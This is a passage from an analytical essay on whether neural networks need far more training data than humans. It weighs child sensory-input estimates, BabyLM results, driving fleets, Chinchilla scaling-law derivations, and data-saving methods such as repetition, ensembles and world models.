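The figure for each fibre is too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded signals from guinea-pig retinas that were viewing natural scenes. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends roughly 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 *bits* per fibre, one eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second eye might add only about 20 per cent. With 200 million waking seconds by age twelve, a child receives

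$$10^{6}\times 10\times 1.2\times 2\times10^{8}=2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

or 300 terabytes. The text needs adjusting too. Training sets have grown to 40 trillion tokens, but much of any text is predictable, and a token of about four characters contains perhaps 4 bits of real information. That makes $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits, and the child's visual input is 15 times as large.

This comparison removes the predictable part of the text but leaves in most of the predictable part of the visual data. The retina does some compression, but it still sends data about the same wall hour after hour. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* therefore argues that the raw rate of sensory data means very little. It points out that image models can usually represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a child received a new picture worth 250 tokens every waking second, the total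 by age twelve would be 50 billion tokens. Patel likewise estimates that people receive tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses by adulthood. By the first estimate, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received 800 times as much as the twelve-year-old. Leading models also train on images, which makes their total larger still.

The same twelve years of vision can therefore be counted as 15 times the model's data or less than a hundredth of it, depending on how much of what a child sees is new information. Nobody has measured that amount, because it depends on what the child already knows.

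Blind people provide a way to test whether the amount of sensory data matters. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts vision at more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain, although he was speaking from memory and says the calculation is controversial. By his figure, a blind twelve-year-old receives at most about a seventh as much information as the text corpus contains. Yet Byrnes and Patel both say blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Neither cites a study. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* is more cautious. It says blind or deaf people do much worse on language tasks but often reason normally about unfamiliar problems.

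The example of blind people is a strong objection to the idea that people are intelligent because their brains receive so much data. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people need some experience of the physical world. A blind child who picks up a cup, feels its weight and hears it break is learning about the same solid objects that other children see. Estimates of how much data the other senses provide also vary widely, and by one estimate hearing, touch, balance and body position together provide as much as vision. People who are both blind and deaf are a harder test. Helen Keller learned language through touch and graduated from university, though she had been able to see and hear until she was 19 months old.

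Children might also learn from better-chosen data than models do. A learner that has to find the dividing line between "low" and "high" on a scale of a million numbers can do it in 20 questions if it chooses which number to ask about, because it can halve the range each time. If it gets random examples, it may need around a million before it sees the two numbers on either side of the line. Children can ask questions and explore, while pretraining gives a model whatever text comes next. But children do not seem to choose very efficiently. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes how its author, as a child, spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he found the sound funny.

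### What people know before they start

People bring years of knowledge to a new game or skill, which helps them look especially efficient when they learn it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps by removing different kinds of familiar cue from a simple platform game. One version replaced recognisable objects, such as keys and ladders, with plain blocks. Others added distracting blocks, hid the platforms with patterned backgrounds, made objects that did the same job look different, or turned the whole game on its side so that gravity no longer pulled downwards.

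Several of these changes slowed players a lot. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising what worked. The researchers also tested a program that learned by trial and error and was rewarded for finding anything surprising. On a smaller version of the game, it did about as well without most of the cues, because it had never used them. It did slow down when similar objects stopped looking alike.

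Familiar cues therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. Even in the hardest version, they knew that objects persist and that pressing a button moves the character, so the benefit of prior knowledge is probably larger. Prior knowledge explains why an adult learns a new game quickly, but not how a child acquired that knowledge from so little data.

One answer is that evolution did much of the learning, so pretraining should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Patel objects that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, whereas *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 megabytes. The second figure is closer, because the genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. The total is about 0.8 gigabytes. Reaching 3 gigabytes requires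 a whole byte for each letter.

The smaller figure strengthens Patel's objection. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that whatever people inherit for language must work for any language, because their genes do not depend on which language they speak.

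A small genome could still contain very useful instructions for learning. An innate interest in surprising things, for example, may take little information to specify. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which rewarded itself for finding new situations, became the first program to beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Earlier programs had failed at some of those games because they almost never gave a reward. Patel thinks that evolution mainly found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain still learns the equivalent of its parameters during life.

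If so, evolution helps to explain the critic's claim that people can learn from less data than networks can, because an inherited talent for learning would be a reason for the difference. It does not make the comparison unfair. The comparison would be unfair only if people had inherited most of the content that a network has to learn, and the genome is too small to hold it.

### Learning to drive

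Driving has some of the most extreme ratios of model data to human data. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

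| | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 330,000 times | 71 times |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

The last column covers everything the teenager has experienced since birth, at 16 waking hours a day. Patel says that even by this count, the companies have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. That range is about right for Tesla but too high for Waymo's road miles. Waymo also trains its system on billions of simulated miles, and counting two billion of those would raise its ratio to nearly 800.

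These figures may still exaggerate how much data the cars needed. A fleet keeps adding miles after its cars have learned to drive, so the total includes ordinary use as well as training. The companies also want their cars to drive better than a newly qualified teenager. American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven, so a company needs a lot of driving to encounter the rarest dangers even once and prepare its cars for them. However, most of a teenager's 16 years of experience had nothing to do with roads.

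The car's computer also limits the size of the network. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, even if nothing else used the memory. Tesla can run much larger networks in its data centres to simulate roads, but the network that steers has to fit in the car. A brain has far more than 32 billion connections, and smaller networks usually need more data to reach the same performance. Some of the extra miles may therefore compensate for the car's limited memory.

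Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with everything a fleet has driven. He proposes a fairer test, in which an existing general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm would end up driving as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have trained it this way, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

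He infers this from what companies have built, and reports no failed attempt at the experiment. The experiment would take a great deal of computing, and the resulting network might be too big for a car, but a company could still show that it worked in a simulator. Companies with so much to gain would probably have pursued such a shortcut if they expected it to work with current methods. Driving is therefore good evidence of a real difference in efficiency, although nobody can say how large it is.

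### Models trained on a child's amount of language

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison between children and language models by limiting the training data. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by the age of 13, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. Warstadt and colleagues took just over half of the first training set from speech and subtitles. Only 5 per cent of the set was speech addressed to children, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of such speech.

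The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. GLUE tests understanding, for example with questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

A third test examines generalisation directly. During fine-tuning, the model sees examples that fit two different rules. For example, it might have to accept "The big dog barked" and reject "A dog barked", where the rule could be that the sentence contains an adjective or that it contains the word "the". New sentences then show which rule the model learned. A score of 1 means it always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one. The test resembles Marcus's test with even numbers, in which the training examples also fit two rules.

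| Model | Training text | Grammar | Understanding | Choice of rule |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best standard model | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |

ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar after training on about one fifteen-thousandth as much text, and it showed a stronger tendency to follow the grammatical rule. Standard models trained on the same text as ELC-BERT did much worse, so its design made a large difference. A critic therefore cannot blame every poor result at this scale on neural networks in general.

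Some of the conditions helped the small models. The organisers removed test questions that contained words rare in the training text. They also fine-tuned the small models for the understanding test, whereas Llama 2 was given only examples in its prompt. Teams could also train their models on the same text as often as they liked, while a child can't hear everything again.

The third round limited models to ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that none of the leading entries in the 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. The best entry scored 39.0 overall, compared with 43.5 for the old design. Some models again came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar, but fell short of it and of people on understanding.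 Nearly all models scored below 60 per cent on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing would give 50.

Charpentier and colleagues also found that 100 million words were not enough for reliable in-context learning, an ability that makes large models so flexible. They cite earlier research showing that the circuits needed for it form only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They also describe a study by Raha Askari and colleagues, which found that such models were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

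Later results continue this pattern. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the public scores of ten models in the 10-million-word category as of 8 September 2026. The team's own model came first with 42.25, only 1.6 points ahead of the lowest of the ten. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the models scored between 36 and 41 per cent, where random guessing would score 37.5. Their grammar scores ranged from 67 to 73 per cent, lower than ELC-BERT's 80 per cent in 2023, but the rules had changed, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

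Most of this work has been in English, though *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) introduced a track for other languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a small model trained only on French that scored 86 per cent on a grammar test written for Quebec French. The best English score in the multilingual track at the time was 81 per cent. This suggests that the success on grammar is not peculiar to English, but it does not show that French is easier to learn, because the tests differ.

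Sometimes the content of the text matters more than the amount. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on 100 million tokens of web text and found nine grammatical patterns on which it did worse than chance. One pattern involves telling "It's herself that Maria blamed" from the incorrect "It's herself that blamed Maria". The model got 37 per cent of such pairs right, and training it on 10 billion tokens did not help. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion training tokens, got only 50 per cent right.

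They then replaced 1 per cent of the small model's training text with text that used the pattern, including about 3,000 relevant sentences. Its score rose to 79 per cent. With only about 30 relevant sentences, it reached 72 per cent. The same method improved the model's scores on eight of the nine patterns, although two of the eight stayed below chance. These results show that a model can need trillions of tokens to learn one pattern simply because ordinary text rarely contains it. However, children do not receive specially written text, and a much larger language model wrote the text used here, so the small model benefited indirectly from the larger model's enormous training set.

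Researchers have also used BabyLM to test popular explanations of why children learn so well. Many teams ordered the training text from easy to hard, as a parent or school might, and gained little or nothing. Adding pictures didn't help much either. In the first round, models that could use other kinds of data often did worse than models trained on 10 million words alone, and in 2024 no entry that learned from both text and images beat the organisers' own models. Current networks may be bad at combining pictures with words, so these results don't show that pictures are useless to children.

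### Models trained on what infants see

Recordings from cameras on infants' heads come closer to a child's experience. The best-known collection, SAYCam, contains 478 hours of video from three infants, recorded about once a week from 6 to 32 months of age. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's recordings, with speech transcribed by hand, and it learned to match some everyday words to pictures. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used speech-recognition software to transcribe all three children's recordings, which gave seven times as much data.

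Learning words this way is hard because people often talk about things that are out of sight. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only the clips whose speech was clear enough and related to the picture, which left 138 of 478 hours. In *BabyVLM*, Wang, Chandra and Liu (2025) rewrote the captions in existing picture collections in the style of speech to children. Models trained on these collections did better on the team's tests than models trained only on SAYCam. This may be because tidy captions are easier to learn from, but the recordings also leave out most of what an infant experiences.

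Networks have done better at learning to see than at learning words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a network trained on 868 hours of infant video, about three months of waking life, to predict parts of the video from other parts. According to the paper, on a wide range of visual tasks it performed about as well as leading models trained with labelled examples, without training on any of those tasks itself. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where each saw a single virtual object, then trained image networks on simulated views from the same chambers. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

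Linking vision to language is still much harder. Lin, Rust and Villar Corrales (2026) write in *EgoBabyVLM* that children learn what words refer to from limited data more robustly than today's best large models do. They built tests from words that occur in a model's training data, so that a model does not fail simply because a word was missing from that data. But the comparison with children is inexact here too. Even 868 hours is only about 5 per cent of the 16,000 hours that LeCun assumed for a four-year-old, and a camera does not record touch or the child's choice of what to do next.

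### How much of the gap is real

For English grammar, nearly all of the gap in data between children and models comes from using large models in the comparison. Large models have trained on tens of thousands of times more words than a child hears, but a well-designed small model can learn most of the grammar from the amount a child hears. It may have to read the same text several times, which takes more computing time but no new data.

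The gap between people and models is larger for in-context learning. If a model needs 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to develop this ability, it needs 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel estimates a person receives in their first 18 years. A three-year-old can already learn a new word from very few examples, after hearing only about 8 to 28 million tokens at the recorded rates. On these figures, the model needs roughly 90 to 600 times as much language as the child. Large models are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than in-context learning would require, so most of their training text must serve some other purpose, such as learning facts and rare skills.

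No comparable figure exists for everyday knowledge and conversation, because no model trained on as many words as a child encounters has reached a child's level. Such models lack the child's sensory experience, but models trained on both words and infant video have not reached that level either. In driving, counting the teenager's whole life reduces the ratio from hundreds of thousands or millions to between 70 and a few thousand. The companies may also have needed fewer miles than their cars have driven.

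Premise 3 is therefore only partly right. Networks seem to need more data than people for some of the most important kinds of learning, even after allowing for what people already know. But much of a large model's data goes towards learning more than any person knows, and the BabyLM results show that two networks can learn different rules from the same words. Critics would do better to rely on comparisons between networks and children with similar experience, where the difference is smaller but harder to explain away.

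## Whether larger models or better training can close the data gap

Networks may need more data than people partly because they are smaller than brains, and partly because developers have had little reason to use less. Knoche points out that while the web still held plenty of unused text, adding more of it was usually cheaper than getting models to learn more from each page. Part of Premise 4 is that larger models will not remove the defect. Scaling laws allow a rough check of this, at least for the need for data.

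### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The exponents determine how quickly these terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. In practice, doubling $N$ or $D$ cuts the corresponding term by only about a fifth.

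Their laboratory, DeepMind, had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The fits implied that a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same amount of computing. The team then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. This result led developers to adopt a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

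The published constants were less reliable than the rule. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered much of the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the constants fitted it badly. The original paper also gave margins of error so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The team calculated new constants of $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

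For Chinchilla, these constants give a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Researchers often convert the loss $L$ into perplexity, which is $e^L$. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.2, so its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

### What unlimited parameters would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues from this law that even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

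Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$. Suppose a developer makes a network 1 per cent larger and cuts its data by 1 per cent. The size term falls by about $\alpha$ per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about $\beta$ per cent of itself. In a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss its budget allows, the two changes cancel out:

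$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term altogether. The developer could then reduce the data from $D$ to some smaller amount $D'$, at which the data term alone equals the old sum of the two terms:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

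The saving is a factor of 8.5 with the published exponents, about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, and 7.1 with Epoch's refit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, fitted the law to results on another collection of web text, requiring the two exponents to be equal. The fitted value was 0.353, which also gives a factor of 7.1.

The answer does not depend heavily on the exact exponents either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) distorted the parameter counts in the original data and recalculated the fit. One kind of distortion moved $\alpha$ from 0.199 to 0.481. With Epoch's value for $\beta$, the saving would be 17 times at the lower value of $\alpha$ and 5 times at the higher. Both exponents would have to be about 0.06 for the saving to reach 100,000 times.

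However, the derivation starts from a compute-optimal model, and developers often train small models on far more data than that because they are cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Olmo 3 was trained on over 170 tokens per parameter. By Epoch's formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data Olmo 3 needs by a factor of 27, but it would still need about 200 billion tokens.

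The table shows how much text a network of each size would need to match Chinchilla's loss, again according to Epoch's formula. The last column compares that amount with the 200 million tokens that Patel estimates a person receives by age 18.

| Parameters | Text needed | Compared with a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 7,000 times |
| 5 trillion | 265 billion tokens | 1,300 times |
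| 150 trillion | 208 billion tokens | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 188 billion tokens | 900 times |

Making the network larger reduces the data it needs, but most of the reduction comes at smaller sizes. Growing it beyond 5 trillion parameters, roughly the size Patel attributes to today's leading models, would cut the remaining data requirement by less than a third, however large it became.

### The brain as a very large network

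Knoche estimates that a human brain has 150 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons. He argues that the brain's size helps to explain why people learn from so little data. AI developers have limited computing power and choose the mix of parameters and data that makes the best use of it. The brain evolved under a different limit, because nobody lives long enough to read trillions of words. The best solution was an enormous network that learns as much as possible from a short life. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models.

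Byrnes concedes that this story "hangs together", and says it is popular among people who think scale is all AI needs. He rejects it because brains differ from language models in many other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and their circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model.

According to the formula, even a network with 150 trillion parameters would need 1,000 times as much text as a person to match Chinchilla. Trained on only 200 million tokens, it would have a loss of about 3.7. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion tokens, and a model that small is far too weak to hold a sensible conversation.

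Counting each synapse as many parameters doesn't close the data gap either. Knoche mentions a study in which imitating a single brain cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers. Byrnes replies that much of a cell's complexity may not be useful, just as describing a transistor's physics takes 22 numbers even though it serves only as a switch. But even if each synapse were worth a thousand parameters, the data requirement would only fall from 208 to 190 billion tokens.

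Some evidence from biology also suggests that size has limited returns. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen notes that brains can survive extensive damage or loss early in development, and that chimpanzees often seem as ingenious as some humans, with brains less than a third the size. If brain size were what makes people learn efficiently, one would expect these differences to matter more.

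One reply from advocates of the brain-size argument is to count everything a person sees and hears. By that count, a twelve-year-old may have received 50 billion tokens, already about a quarter of what the brain-sized network would need. But the scaling law describes training on text, and nobody has shown that a token of vision can replace a token of text in it. Blind people also reason well without visual data.

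The other reply is that loss may be the wrong thing to compare. As Gwern points out, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A person might therefore resemble a huge network with little training and a high loss, but people reason better than language models with a high loss. Gwern suggests that people may be better at predicting the tokens that matter most. The formula cannot capture this because it counts every token equally. The formula is good evidence that larger networks will not become efficient at predicting text, but weaker evidence about learning to reason.

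### What the formula assumes

The law adds the size and data terms together, so an extra token reduces the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a huge one. If larger networks learn more from each token, the derivation underestimates what size can do. The derivation also assumes that the model is trained on its text only once and that developers keep using the same training method. Finally, a model with 150 trillion parameters would be about 9,000 times larger than the largest model used to fit the law.

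That last assumption is a serious weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that when the law was fitted to smaller training runs and tested on much larger ones, its predictions got worse the further it extrapolated. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, adds that the law fails when data is scarce. As $D$ shrinks, the predicted loss rises without limit, but it should level off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The law also cannot represent overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

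Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, came closer to testing the limit directly. They took 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel's eighteen-year-old has received, and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computing. With ordinary settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it overfitted. The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps shrinking the parameters during training so that the network holds on only to patterns that recur. The largest networks needed over 30 times the usual amount. Larger networks then always did better, and the loss followed

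$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions. The exponent is three times the one in the Chinchilla law, so networks do benefit from size faster than the law implies. But they also reach the limit sooner. By this formula, a network of 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the best possible loss.

Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large network would match their ordinary recipe with 2.29 times less text. This is consistent with the factor of 7, because their ordinary recipe already used networks far larger than the compute-optimal size of about 10 million parameters and read the text several times. Their experiment is small, and the estimate for an infinitely large network is also an extrapolation. Still, adding parameters soon stopped helping, which supports Patel's conclusion in conditions where the Chinchilla law is least reliable.

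### How long the text will last

Companies now have a practical reason to use text more efficiently. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computing requires about twice the text, so demand for text would double every year while supply hardly changed.

Estimates of when public human-written text will run out differ by a couple of years. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that training sets would match the whole stock of this text in 2026. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives 2028 as the date by which it will be nearly exhausted. These are forecasts, and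 companies that do not publish their training sets may already have used up the text or may still be some way from doing so.

Running out of public text would not stop training, but progress would depend more on private data, generated text and better methods. At the rate above, a method that let models learn four times as much from each token would delay the shortage by about two years.

### Getting more from the same text

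The simplest such method is to train on the same text again. One pass changes the parameters only a little for each sentence, so the model can still learn from a second. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were almost as good as training on the same number of fresh tokens. Four passes over 10 trillion tokens would therefore be almost as good as one pass over 40 trillion different tokens, and would take no more computing. The benefit of further passes falls quickly.

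Eventually, repetition does harm. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling* describes a version of the Chinchilla law for a model that reads $U$ different tokens $R$ times. The data term counts every token the model reads, repeats included, but the law also adds a penalty for overfitting:

$$\text{penalty}=P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\,\frac{N^{\kappa}}{U^{\gamma\kappa}}.$$

Here $P$ and the exponents are fitted constants. The penalty is zero when $R$ is 1. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that it otherwise grows more than proportionally with both the number of passes and the size of the network. Under this law, adding parameters without limit to a model that repeats its text would make the penalty grow without limit, unless developers also change how they train the model.

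Kim and colleagues did so by combining strong weight decay with an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random parameters and whose predictions are averaged. One theory of why this works is that each network learns a different subset of the useful clues in the text. An ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary recipe with 3.75 times less text. The projected reduction is 5.17 times as the number and size of the networks grow without limit.

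An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but its output can be used to train a single network. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, then trained one network of that size on the generated text and the original text. The single network kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Most of the extra computation would therefore be needed only once, during training.

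Baron and colleagues tuned this approach further in October 2026, on 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe for repeated data, the loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as they used more computing. They brought it below 3.20 with ten times the computing by adding networks to the ensemble and adjusting weight decay and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This reduced perplexity by 14 per cent.

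The apparent size of such gains depends on the comparison. *q0* (2026) describes entries to Slowrun, a contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens with no limit on computing. Its starting recipe already matched reference models trained on 1 billion tokens, so it appeared to need only a tenth of the data, and the new method improved on that. But the reference models did very badly when trained on only 100 million tokens, with a loss of 4.73, so much of the gain came from replacing a recipe that did not suit small data sets.

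It is also unclear whether these gains would hold at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the fivefold saving to persist, because loss fell at nearly the same rate with more data under every recipe. The largest training sets are over ten thousand times bigger. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied repetition and paraphrasing in models of up to 600 million parameters. They found that extra computing became a poorer substitute for new text as models and data sets grew. The two groups did not study the same methods, so both findings could be right, but the finding by Qin and colleagues is a reason not to extrapolate the fivefold saving to trillions of tokens.

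*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (November 2026) describes a larger test, of a network with about 700 million parameters that runs text through the same layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. After training on 233 billion tokens, the network matched the loss of an ordinary network of the same size trained on 400 billion, 1.7 times as many. Each token took about twice as much computing to process, but because the network needed fewer tokens, it used only about 16 per cent more computing in total.

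Knoche describes a 2025 method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which uses relationships between documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although a news report and a textbook chapter may explain the same eclipse in different ways. The method searches the training text for pairs of similar documents, then trains a model to write one document from the other. That model produces new documents for the main training run. To write another document on the same theme, the model has to infer what the original is about.

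Researchers tested the method on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, with up to a trillion training tokens. It produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. If scores rose by the same amount with each doubling of the text, that gain would match the gain from about six times as much text. The researchers compared the method with training on repeated copies of the original text for the same number of tokens, so the comparison left out the computing needed to find the pairs and write the documents.

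### Training on patterns without words

Lee and colleagues tried to teach networks useful skills before training them on any language. They used cellular automata, grids of cells that all change according to one local rule. Here, each cell in a 12-by-12 grid has one of ten states, and a small network with random parameters determines the cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Every training sequence follows a different rule. To predict what comes next, the language model must infer the rule from the earlier grids, much as it must infer an unfamiliar task from a prompt.

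The team discarded sequences that were too repetitive, then trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of the rest before moving on to ordinary text. These models typically ended with 4 to 6 per cent lower perplexity than models that skipped the first stage, and they reached the same perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. The grids also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of real text. This result was encouraging for anyone who thinks people learn quickly because evolution gave them good priors, since a short program had apparently given the models some good priors.

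In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues cast doubt on this result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced a gain of 5.4 per cent with the original settings, then made the random starting values for the network's representations of tokens much smaller. Models trained with and without the grids both improved, but those without them improved more, and the gap closed. Training on the grids had been compensating for poor starting values. When total computing was held equal, none of the artificial first stages that they tried led to a lower loss than training only on real text. Their largest model had 881 million parameters, so they did not repeat the original test at 3 billion.

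Even with better starting values, the grids did help in one case, when they were added to the training on text and the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of it. By 1 billion tokens the benefit had gone. So an artificial prior may be useful to a learner with as little language as a child, but it does not reduce the trillions of tokens that large models use. Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they moved on to text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

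None of these methods comes near to closing the raw data gap. Their savings can't simply be multiplied together, because the fivefold figure already includes larger networks and repeated text. Even with a fiftyfold saving, a model that now trains on 15 trillion tokens would need 1,500 times as much language as a person receives by age 18. The prospects are better for narrower skills. A model seems to develop in-context learning after 12 to 25 times as much language as a person receives by that age. A fivefold saving would close much of that gap if a method that lowers loss also made this ability appear earlier.

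### Practising in imagination

The largest reductions in the data needed for training have so far come in games. A program can learn a world model, a network that predicts the result and reward of each action. It can then practise on those predictions, so it needs less experience of the real game. Knoche considers this the most important technique missing from language models.

One example is EfficientZero V2, from 2024. Before each move, it tries out several actions in its world model and looks further ahead along the most promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved model to learn from the same experience again. In a test on 26 Atari games, it was limited to 100,000 actions in each, about two hours of play. It beat the human score on 15 games, and its median score was 1.29 times the human level.

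That is a striking result for a network that starts with no knowledge of objects, ladders or enemies, and it refutes the general claim that neural networks must learn more slowly than people. But most of the network's wins were in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got about 100 points and the human tester got about 70,000. People can guess what is worth exploring because they already know what a building or a clue is.

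Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It trained a world model on the recordings, practised entirely inside that model, and then managed to find diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of actions. Earlier systems that copied human players did worse with 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 also needed few records of which keys the players had pressed. A version with these records for only 100 hours of video learned most of what a version with all of them learned about the effects of actions. Still, 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life.

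Byrnes objects that such savings do not make programs resemble people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing some 40 million games against itself. Later work showed that it could have simulated nearly all of these internally once it knew the rules, but he thinks the 40 million still matter. People take in nothing new while replaying a game mentally, so they must divide their limited hours between replay and new experience. One commenter suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes did not find this plausible.

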